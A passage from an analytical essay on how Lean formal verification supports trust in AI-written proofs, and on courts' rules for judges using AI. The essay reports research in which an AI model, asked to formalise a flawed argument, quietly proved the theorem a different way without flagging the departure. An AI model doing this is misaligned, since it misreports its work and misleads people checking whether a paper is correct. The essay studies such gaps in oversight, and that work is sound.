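Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013, mainly to show that programs were free of bugs. De Moura (2025) uses odd numbers to introduce Lean, and a small theorem about them shows how it works.

The user starts by defining a whole number *n* as odd if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1, then formally states the theorem, for instance that if *n* is odd, then *n*² is odd. The proof has to give a whole number that, when doubled and increased by 1, equals *n*². Since *n* = 2*k* + 1, we have *n*² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, so the number is 2*k*² + 2*k*. A user who mistakenly gives 2*k*² + *k* gets an error message, because 2(2*k*² + *k*) + 1 is 4*k*² + 2*k* + 1, which equals *n*² only if *k* is 0.

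Lean lets authors use shortcuts so that they don't have to spell out every line of algebra. A large part of the software, the elaborator, expands these shortcuts into a complete argument in a very simple logical language. A much smaller part, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. If the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so only the kernel has to be reliable. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether the accounts balance without knowing the business. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry" while they work, but a finished proof cannot contain any gaps. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have written in Lean.

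This arrangement meets both conditions for delegation. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) had AI systems write proofs that cryptographic software is correct. They didn't need to trust those systems because the kernel checked every proof. The people checking a proof don't need to fully understand it either. According to slides from Lean (2026), the mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with only minor corrections, without fully understanding the proof.

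Until recently the obstacle was the labour of formalisation, which means rewriting a proof in a proof assistant's language. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, published in August 2025, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn estimated that formalising a one-page textbook proof took days or even weeks. AI systems now do this work, which mathematicians call autoformalisation. Around the start of September 2026, Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents running its model Claude had written in eleven days. It contained 13 million lines and 30,300 intermediate theorems. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who held a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself.

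### What a Lean check leaves to trust

Anyone who relies on a Lean proof still has to trust the kernel, and Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Lean can also export a proof as a plain file, so a sceptic can check it with a program she wrote herself.

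Trusting a proof also means trusting its axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. One false axiom is enough to prove anything. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third makes objects equal if a construction treats them as equivalent. Few mathematicians would object to any of them.

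*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows how an added axiom can lead Lean to accept a bogus proof. The researchers found an error in the function that extracts part of a text. When they requested a part starting at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. They used this mismatch to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction they derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, which Lean marked as accepted with blue ticks. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof relied on a command that accepts the output of compiled code as true. That command adds a fourth axiom to Lean's standard three, and anyone who asks Lean to list the theorem's axioms will see it. Lean's developers fixed the error within five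 days.

No software can check the last item, the match between the formal statement and the real problem. The kernel confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. If the author typed a weaker statement, by mistake or on purpose, the proof can be valid without solving the real problem. A person who knows the subject has to read the statement and every definition it uses.

### Navier–Stokes: a proof with a published paper

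The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether an idealised three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving it.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that a fluid starting at rest can blow up, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The construction needs an outside force to push the fluid, which two of the four routes to the prize in the official problem text permit. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the money. On 11 September Clay said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried".

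OpenAI released a conventional paper and a Lean version of the proof. In the Superinteressante interview *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, De Moura says that members of the Lean community ran the Lean version, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long, through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed. This is good evidence for the theorem, but it turned out to be weak evidence for the conventional paper.

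### Yang–Mills: a proof with the paper withheld

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but nobody had shown that the theory makes sense mathematically without approximations. The Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

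OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved existence. According to the announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the model had produced a prose proof by 9 September, and OpenAI waited for the Lean version, which was finished on 16 October. OpenAI asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, to lead a group of assessors. *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), in Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that Gross recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

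On 10 November the five said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines, corresponded to the problem, and they published it. They did not publish the 1,147-page prose proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Readers can therefore rerun the computer's part of the check but cannot read the model's original argument.

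The dispute that followed concerned the statement. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem text rules out this kind of existence proof. The text, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the author also establishes properties of the limit. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on shows the difficulty. It stays within a bounded range, so some selection of its terms must have a limit. But one selection has the limit 1 and another has the limit −1, so someone who knows only that a limit exists knows little about it. Physicists build Yang–Mills theory as a limit of approximations. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the paper released with the code concedes it does not prove the limit for infinite space is unique. The paper also does not prove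 the mass gap.

If Woit is right, the logic of the code still holds, but OpenAI has proved something weaker than it advertised. The assessors judged that the existence part of the problem had been met, and one of them co-wrote the text that Woit cites, so his reading is not obviously the better one. But OpenAI convened the assessors, and they would be more convincing if they explained publicly why the exclusion doesn't apply. The kernel cannot settle this question, because mathematicians have to agree on what counts as existence before anyone can check that a theory exists.

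### Riemann: a proof released only as code

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), which determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved it. He released 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable proof. He considered a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages unreadable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

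Eight days earlier Buzzard had set out four questions for anyone claiming a proof "verified in Lean": is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean? On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in Alpöge's favour and certified both the statement and the proof.

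The statement was the easiest part to defend, because Alpöge had not written it. It was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project it came from. The one-line statement is that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Specialists had vetted it long before anyone had a reason to distort it. The community then put the statement in a separate file and used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

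Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the most detailed log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. The exported proof is about 61.6 gigabytes, and nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, accepted it after 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads. Five modules hit a third checker's step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it.

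Alpöge's library uses Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the text-cutting bug that Trail of Bits found. Sutherland's log rules out an exploit of that bug, since the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. The log also shows that Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model helped to find the proof, which in principle weakens the checks' independence. However, dozens of other people compiled the library and obtained the same export file, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the test.

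Outside specialists have confirmed both the formal statement and the proof, though press reports disagree about this. The joint certification of 21 November confirmed that the formal statement is the real problem, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had already covered it when Binayak Dasgupta wrote in Hindustan Times that nobody beyond the team had yet reported confirming this. His article quotes posts from 23 and 24 November. Sources also differ on Lean's own kernel. The communities list it among the programs that checked the exported file, while *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's run of that check was still going on 22 November. He had already put every module through the Lean kernel separately, so this discrepancy matters little.

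The Clay institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The listing doesn't indicate doubt about the proof, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof. The referees of the Kepler conjecture proof needed four years to become that sure. Mathematicians have so far learned very little from the new proof.

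On the day he released the Riemann proof, Alpöge also posted a 79-page paper with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, claiming a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they have not yet released, so nobody else can fully check the result.

### A valid Lean proof of a false argument

A Lean proof and a prose proof of the same theorem can differ, and people who see the first may wrongly trust the second. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* with a school-level theorem, that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this argument: *p*(*x*) equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and both factors are nonnegative, so *p*(*x*) is too.

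The argument contains two errors. At *x* = 0 the claimed factorisation gives (−1)(1)² = −1, but *p*(0) = 1. Even if the factorisation were right, the conclusion would not follow, because *x* − 1 is negative for every *x* below 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The square is never negative, and *x* + 1 is nonnegative when *x* ≥ −1, so the theorem is still true.

The researchers asked the model to write their argument in Lean as code that compiles. It instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation. A user who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that Lean had verified the original argument, though no version of that argument could have passed Lean's check.

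They trace the problem to how such systems work. The system uses the prose proof as a guide, writes some Lean, runs the checker and revises until the checker accepts. This loop tests whether the code proves the theorem, but not whether it follows the prose. If the prose contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from the prose. The result is useful to someone who wants the theorem proved, but it misleads anyone trying to find out whether the paper is right.

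### Four derivatives in the paper, five in the code

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code, which OpenAI had described as a formalisation of the paper's results. One lemma in the paper concerns an operation *N*, which measures how fast a function *F* changes along a fixed slanted direction, and the inverse *N*⁻¹, which recovers a function from that rate of change. The lemma limits how large the recovered function and its derivatives can be. Write ‖*F*‖ₘ for the largest value that *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *m* reaches. The two versions are

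paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

where *C* and *K* are constants that do not depend on *F*. To control *m* derivatives of the output, the paper needs *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, and the Lean code needs *m* + 5.

The extra derivative comes from a different way of adding up waves. Any such function is a sum of waves, each with a frequency of size *k*. Taking *m* derivatives multiplies a wave by up to about *k*^*m*, and undoing *N* can multiply it by another factor of *k*. A bound on *r* derivatives of *F* means its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/*k*^*r*. The combined size is therefore *k*^(*m*+1) / *k*^(*m*+4) = 1/*k*³ when *r* = *m* + 4, and 1/*k*⁴ when *r* = *m* + 5. The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, where the sum is finite whenever the power is above 2, so both versions work, but *m* + 3 would not have been enough.

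The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more about *F*. This doesn't affect the final theorem, since the Lean lemma assumes that *F* has derivatives of every order and the code proves the blow-up with the weaker bound. But a mathematician who wants to apply the paper's bound to a function with only *m* + 4 derivatives cannot rely on the Lean proof. The paper's reasoning for four derivatives looks plausible, and the sum it relies on converges, but no machine has checked that step.

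A second, more fundamental mismatch concerns a term involving the fluid's pressure. The paper and the code both bound this term, but the bounds depend on different quantities and the proofs use different inequalities, so neither bound can simply replace the other. The researchers found both mismatches with the help of GPT-6 Astra, which took just over three minutes for each. They then confirmed them by hand, which they describe as slow and delicate work.

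They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem can therefore be correct even though the paper still needs ordinary refereeing. The consequence is more awkward for Yang–Mills, where the million lines of code may establish the theorem but do not show that the 1,147 pages are correct, and outsiders cannot compare the two.

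### When the statement itself is mistranslated

In all of these cases people had a short theorem to inspect. The risk grows when an AI system also translates the definitions and statements, because the checker then has no fixed statement to check against. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, since every *n* is *n* + 0. But in Lean's Mathlib library, the function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function compiles without an error, and Lean will then verify algebra about a number that doesn't exist.

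A larger example came in the spring of 2026, when Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. For one book, Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, could not find one of these without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Another reader found that the successes in algebraic geometry were exactly the results that Mathlib already contained. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful, and they evidently missed many of the errors.

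Axiom Math, a start-up, says it has formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work of some 7,654 pages, in about 16 million lines (Mehta gives the figures in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). It may have done much better than Meta, but somebody has to compare thousands of statements with the originals to find out, and one wrong definition can spoil every theorem built on it.

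Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible mathematical text, whether its definitions make sense and so whether a faithful translation exists. This rules out a perfect translator. The result matters less for ordinary use, because the proof relies on specially constructed definitions, and a number theorist can still read one line about the zeta function and see that it is right. In practice, checking is limited by how many such lines experts have time to read.

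### What carries over to courts and culture

Several parts of a judgment can be checked in the same way. A clerk can look up each citation, compare each quotation with the source, and confirm whether a party filed an appeal within 28 days. Arithmetic is just as easy to check. If a draft awards simple interest at 8% a year on £12,000 for 90 days, anyone can confirm that 12,000 × 0.08 × 90/365 is £236.71. None of these checks depends on who wrote the draft, so a court loses little by letting a machine produce this material, provided somebody does the checks.

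Some public decisions consist almost entirely of such rules. Mehta mentions that researchers in France have used formal verification, the method behind Lean, to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. The formal statement is a difficulty here too, because a programmer has to turn the statute into code before anyone can verify the software against it. That is straightforward when the law sets an amount per child, but when a benefit depends on whether two people live as a couple, the programmer must choose a definition that the legislature did not write. Of the two doctrines in the GPT-5 experiment, Wyoming's place-of-accident rule could be coded as it stands, but for South Dakota's standard someone would first have to decide what makes a relationship "significant".

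Summaries of long case files are harder to check. A judge can quickly compare each sentence with the page it came from, but she can rule out omissions only by reading the whole file, in which case the software has saved her no work. Lean's kernel rejects a proof with a missing step, whereas a summary that leaves out a witness statement produces no error message.

Credibility and proportionality are hard to check for another reason. If a judge finds that a witness lied about a meeting, a second judge can listen to the same evidence and form her own view, but she is then deciding the question again. Her agreement is some reassurance, but it doesn't prove the finding correct in the way that checking a multiplication proves the answer. Appeal courts acknowledge this difficulty when they defer to the trial judge who saw the witness. Text messages that place the witness elsewhere can be checked,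 and sometimes they settle the matter. Nobody can verify that a sentence is proportionate, because there is no known correct sentence to compare it with.

Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, draws a similar distinction in physics. Head Topics reports his view that the Yang–Mills result shows what language models can do when the target is fixed and the criteria are written down, and that choosing the right physical principles is a different kind of task. A novelist has no such fixed target. A publisher can check a manuscript for plagiarism and historical errors, but no such check will show whether the book is worth reading. News falls in between, because an editor can check a quotation against the recording and a figure against the council's accounts, but can't check in the same way whether the story deserved the front page.

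It will often be sensible for courts and publishers to give machines the parts of the work that somebody can check and keep the rest. But the reader receives all the parts in one document. A judgment whose citations and sums are all correct looks reliable throughout, including the paragraph in which the court disbelieves the tenant. In the same way, a Lean certificate lent credit to a paper whose lemmas it did not cover. A court that uses such checks could mark which passages they covered, so that the judge and the losing party know where to look more closely.

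## Letting AI assist while a person signs

A clerk can check every citation and sum in a draft judgment, but somebody still has to answer for the passages that can't be checked that way. Most courts with rules on AI give that duty to the judge who signs. They let AI prepare material, but the judge decides the case and is fully responsible for the result, whatever software she used.

### Why courts rely on the signature

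The law gives the power to decide cases to particular people. A judge rules in the name of the state because the state appointed her, and it has not appointed any software. Because she signs the ruling, everyone also knows where to direct a complaint. The losing party can appeal, and a disciplinary body can investigate her for signing something she never read. None of this requires new legislation, and the losing party doesn't have to find out whether a mistake began with the judge, a clerk or a software company. Quebec's chief justices took this position in guidelines they signed in August 2026: "No error can be attributed to the tool used", as translated in Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*.

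Courts also hope to save time. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, made 135 recommendations for speeding up the criminal courts of England and Wales, according to Legal Cheek's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* (2026). He would let AI draft documents, summarise case files and spot gaps in prosecution files, but he warned against tools that forecast outcomes. He also suggested that courts could rely on AI summaries of witness statements for case management decisions, such as how long a trial will need, according to Nation.Cymru's *Justice Secretary David Lammy to push for more use of AI* (2026). The Law Society, which represents solicitors, had reservations, particularly about machine interpreting, where a lost nuance could misrepresent someone's evidence.

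### The paragraph Birss already knew

In 2023 Sir Colin Birss, then a Court of Appeal judge specialising in intellectual property, used ChatGPT to write one paragraph summarising an area of law for a judgment. In remarks quoted by Legal Cheek, he took full personal responsibility for the paragraph. He said ChatGPT had done a task that he was about to do himself, and that he knew the answer and "could recognise an answer as being acceptable".

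This account implies that the person who signs could have done the task themselves, which is a stricter condition than a promise to check the output. Birss had worked in the field for decades, so he would probably have noticed a wrong paragraph at once. A new judge with no experience of patents could type the same request, receive the same paragraph and sign it just as sincerely, but she would be much less likely to notice a mistake.

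The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales, offers much of this condition as general advice. Judges may use AI to find material they "would recognise as correct" but don't have at hand. AI is a poor way to look for new information they cannot verify.

A judge can meet the condition for a paragraph on law she already knows, but not for a summary of a file she has not read. However well she knows contract law, she can learn what the parties wrote to each other only from the file. The guidance therefore requires judges always to read the underlying documents.

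A judge who follows the rule and reads the whole file saves little time. At 40 pages an hour, a 300-page file takes her seven and a half hours to read, and the software might save her only an hour, by replacing an hour and a half of writing a summary with half an hour of checking one. If she reads only the summary, she finishes in ten minutes, so a judge with a long backlog has a strong reason to break the rule. Leveson's proposal is easier to defend because it concerns case management decisions, where a mistake often wastes only some court time. But these decisions can also limit which witnesses the court will hear, and an omission there could do serious harm.

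Birss has since described another way of working, in which he writes the draft himself and has AI check it for internal inconsistencies, according to New Law Journal. He doesn't always agree with what it flags, but he has clarified wording as a result. A false alarm wastes a minute of his time. If the software misses a real inconsistency, the judgment is no worse than it would be without AI, unless relying on the software has made him proofread less carefully.

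### How the rules differ

The 2025 guidance advises individual judges. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which Birss issued in October 2026, mainly guides the senior judges and officials who choose the tools judges use. Besides its ban on letting AI determine outcomes, the statement forbids using AI to displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve "every AI output used in judicial work" (quoted in Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the United Kingdom and have web access disabled. A central steering group assesses each new product or use before it can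 go ahead.

The courts ran pilots to test the first tools and how much human checking their output needed. The Ministry of Justice plans a further trial of AI that would analyse case material and do legal research for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases (Scottish Legal News). The 2025 guidance lists legal research as a task for which AI is not recommended, so the trial will need tools that lead judges to sources they can verify.

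Quebec's four chief justices set stricter limits in the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which cover the province's courts from the municipal level to the Court of Appeal. They had recent reason for caution, since La Presse reported in March 2026 that a Quebec decision cited case law that did not exist. The guidelines advise judges against using AI to weigh evidence, reason about the law or draft any part of the reasons for a decision. A judge may have AI correct, rephrase or translate text she wrote herself, such as a lecture, but not a draft judgment.

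The guidelines are formally recommendations, though parts of them use the words "must not". They also restrict the uses they permit. For example, judges may obtain a strictly descriptive summary of testimony, but they should not enter confidential or identifiable data, or submit recordings until the courts have evaluated a tool for the purpose. None of the four courts has an approved AI tool yet. A Quebec judge who follows the guidelines can therefore use AI for very little work with case material, whereas English judges have two secure systems.

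The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published new guidelines on 20 October 2026. Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026) describes how they classify uses of AI as permitted, limited or prohibited. The table shows these categories alongside the other rules.

| | Permitted | Permitted with extra limits | Prohibited or advised against |
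|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Administrative work; preparing presentations; summaries, if checked | Finding familiar law, if checked against authoritative sources | Determining outcomes; displacing judicial reasoning; assessing evidence; exercising discretion |
| Quebec courts | Nothing without strict conditions | Rephrasing the judge's own text, except draft judgments; chronologies of facts the judge has identified; descriptive summaries; searches within chosen documents | Legal reasoning; weighing evidence; determining outcomes; drafting reasons |
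| Canadian Judicial Council | Administrative and drafting help; chronologies of undisputed facts; summaries, if checked; improving the form of the judge's own text | Spotting inconsistencies in evidence; finding ranges of sentences or damages; translating preliminary reasons | Deciding questions of law or fact; assessing credibility; exercising discretion; deciding guilt or sentence; uploading court documents to outside tools |

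Both Canadian texts apply to judges of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal, but they differ on using AI to find inconsistencies in evidence. The council treats this use as high-risk but allows it if the judge verifies the result independently. An optional checklist attached to the Quebec guidelines advises against asking AI to evaluate credibility or coherence. Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer quoted by Vernier (2026) in *Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire*, agrees with the substance of Quebec's rules but objects that limiting AI to neutral summaries ignores its strength, which is finding inconsistencies. He would rather require judges to be trained before they use the tools.

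The council's position seems better on this point, at least for courts with a secure tool. If software reports that a witness gave one date on page 31 and another on page 212, the judge can read both pages and decide whether the difference matters. That is far easier than checking a neutral summary for omissions.

New York's courts put more weight on confidentiality. The Unified Court System (2025) announced an interim policy for all its judges and staff, who remain solely responsible for their work. According to CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*, judges and staff may not enter party names or docket numbers into AI systems outside the courts' control. Public court records also count as confidential, because a court may later seal them.

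UNESCO's guidelines for courts, published in December 2025, are broader and not tied to any one legal system. They set out 15 principles, including human oversight and transparency, and give separate advice to individual judges and to the organisations that run courts. This division matters because a judge who can check an AI-generated paragraph can hardly audit the product that generated it.

### Two courts that had to judge an actual use

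In January 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that an autistic child need not pay certain fees for therapy. He put four questions to ChatGPT, including whether the law exempted such a child, and reproduced the answers in his ruling. In judgment T-323 of August 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court held that he had not violated due process, because he had consulted ChatGPT after reaching his decision and giving reasons for it. The court also held that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning and ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines.

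In South Africa, judges are settling such questions case by case while a committee finishes a draft policy. ITWeb reports that the Judges' Conference in July 2026 called for clear rules on permitted and prohibited uses. In *FJL v TGO*, Judge Ingrid Opperman distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as "a decision-maker or verifier of last instance", and held that the author is responsible for accuracy. Vanessa Manson, an attorney, reads this as allowing even AI drafting if the judge checks the work.

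Opperman's mention of verification matters because a judge might otherwise ask one chatbot to draft and another to check. An earlier South African case, *Mavundla v MEC*, shows the danger. Judge E Bezuidenhout suspected that lawyers had cited invented precedents and, as an experiment, asked ChatGPT about them. The chatbot confirmed that one case existed, although the court could not find it, and named the supposed judge.

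*Absa Bank v Masina*, decided in August 2026, is a harder test of Opperman's distinction. Masina was R98,204.30 behind on payments for a Mercedes and argued that the bank had not credited payments he had made manually. Judge J Wentzel-Thompson asked ChatGPT to reconcile Masina's records with the bank's ledger and disclosed this in the judgment. After examining the result, the judge declared it accurate. The reconciliation showed that the bank had credited the payments, and the judge ordered Masina to return the car.

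ChatGPT was an assistant here under Opperman's test because a person checked the result and took responsibility for it. The Quebec guidelines would advise against this use because the reconciliation concerned a disputed fact. The Canadian Judicial Council's rules would also prevent a judge from uploading the court's documents to ChatGPT.

The case meets Birss's condition, since any judge can match payments with ledger entries, but how the judge checks still matters. Suppose a borrower lists five payments of R4,000 and the ledger shows four. A faulty reconciliation could match one ledger entry to two payments. A judge who goes down the list will find a plausible entry beside every payment, and will discover the mistake only if she compares the list's total of R20,000 with the ledger's R16,000. Arthur Goldstuck, a technology analyst, tells ITWeb that judges who use AI on disputed evidence should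 say so and keep a record of the input, the output, the model and the checks. A judge could also send the reconciliation to both sides before ruling, since the borrower is well placed to notice a missing payment.

Judges in England and Wales have no general duty to disclose that they used AI, because they don't have to describe their preparatory work. The Canadian Judicial Council takes a similar view of individual judges' use of AI. Keeping this private is reasonable when AI has only tidied a sentence, but it weakens accountability when AI has helped to settle a disputed fact, because the losing party cannot challenge a summary or calculation she doesn't know about.

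In England and Wales, a signature may soon not be enough for some documents that parties file. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, has proposed that witnesses of fact certify that AI neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). For lawyers' written arguments, it proposed only to emphasize the lawyers' personal responsibility. The difference makes sense because an opponent can't look up a witness's memory the way they can look up a precedent that a lawyer cites.

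### When a summary or a draft settles the outcome

All these rules depend on a distinction between assisting and deciding, but an AI summary can determine the outcome of a case by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a warehouse worker claims £6,300 in unpaid overtime and the file holds twelve emails. The summary accurately reports eleven, in which the manager says that overtime needs written approval, but omits the twelfth, a two-line reply in which he approves the worker's hours. The judge checks every sentence of the summary against its source, finds no mistake and signs a ruling dismissing the claim for lack of written approval.

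The Quebec guidelines try to address this by separating two kinds of selection. Descriptive selection reports what somebody said and in what order, which the judge can check against the source, and AI may help with it. Normative selection determines what is relevant, decisive or credible, and only the judge may do it. But a five-page summary of a 200-page transcript leaves out most of the transcript, and the software has to treat the omitted parts as less important. The judge can avoid this by setting the criterion herself. If she asks for every email that mentions overtime, she has decided what is relevant, and the software only has to find those emails, though it may miss some.

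A first draft can influence a judge through the question it opens with. Suppose a worker quits after her employer halves her shifts. One draft might open with the question of whether she resigned voluntarily, and another with whether the employer's conduct forced her out. Both can cite the same precedents correctly. But a judge who starts from the first of these may never seriously consider the second question, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The Quebec checklist sensibly includes confirming that the judge formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of that analysis, but judges are free to ignore the checklist.

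The Colombian judge's defence also rested on this order, and the American judges who had AI draft opinions only after deciding followed it too. Deciding first keeps the draft from influencing the decision, but it doesn't replace the check that writing provides. Judges sometimes reach a conclusion, try to justify it and find that the opinion "won't write", so they change their minds. A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any outcome, including one that the judge would have abandoned if she had tried to explain it herself. In their press release (2026), Quebec's chief justices insisted that generative AI cannot do the judging even in part. If writing the reasons is part of judging, this principle is a strong argument for their ban on AI-drafted reasons.

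### Whether assistance is safer than delegation

Some legal scholars reject the assumption that AI is safer when it helps a judge than when it replaces her. They argue that a judge who mostly monitors software becomes less alert and gradually loses the skills she needs to correct it. She then approves what it produces, so the court has delegated the decision without admitting it. Delegating the decision openly would at least require a legal basis and a demanding test of the system, whereas a court may accept a weaker system as an assistant because it expects the judge to catch the errors.

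A simple calculation shows when this argument succeeds. Let *d* be the share of wrong decisions by a system good enough to decide alone, *a* the share of wrong drafts by a system that a court accepts as an assistant, and *c* the share of those errors that the judge catches. Leaving aside any mistakes she adds, assistance produces fewer wrong rulings only if

*a*(1 − *c*) < *d*.

If the court would use the same system either way, then *a* = *d* and a judge who catches any errors improves the result. But suppose the court would demand an error rate of 4% for a system that decides alone and accept 10% for an assistant. The judge must then catch more than 60% of the assistant's errors for the rulings to be more accurate than if the system decided alone. If she catches half, 5% of the rulings are wrong, compared with 4% without her.

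Human approval has already failed in police work. According to Nation.Cymru, a British force's report on banning Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a match referred to an earlier game that never took place. Microsoft Copilot had invented the game, and the report helped police justify the ban. One of the two secure systems available to English judges is also based on Copilot, though it is a protected version with rules on its use.

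Courts would probably reply that the calculation leaves out the purpose of the signature. Even if both arrangements produced the same number of wrong rulings, a judge's signature would still let a losing party appeal and have a person answer for the ruling. Courts could add that they test assistants. In England and Wales the steering group must approve a tool before judges use it, which should keep *a* from rising far above *d*. This is a good answer to the claim that assistance lets weak software in, provided the group tests each tool together with the judges who will use it.

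The scholars propose a clearer division of labour that doesn't require robot judges. Software would take over whole tasks that don't need a judge, while judges would keep the tasks that do. Transcribing a hearing, for example, could go to software because everyone in the room can correct the record. Where the judge's work and the software's can't be separated, as in drafting reasons, a court would have to choose openly between a person and a machine, even if that meant banning AI from the task.

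Quebec's guidelines come close to this, while the English rules accept more overlap. The English approach has a practical advantage, because judges without an approved tool may turn to an untested public chatbot. But its safety depends on *c*, which a signature doesn't show, and research on people who monitor automated systems gives reason to doubt that *c* is high. Before a court lets judges use a drafting tool on real cases, it could plant errors in practice drafts and count how many the judges find.

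## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

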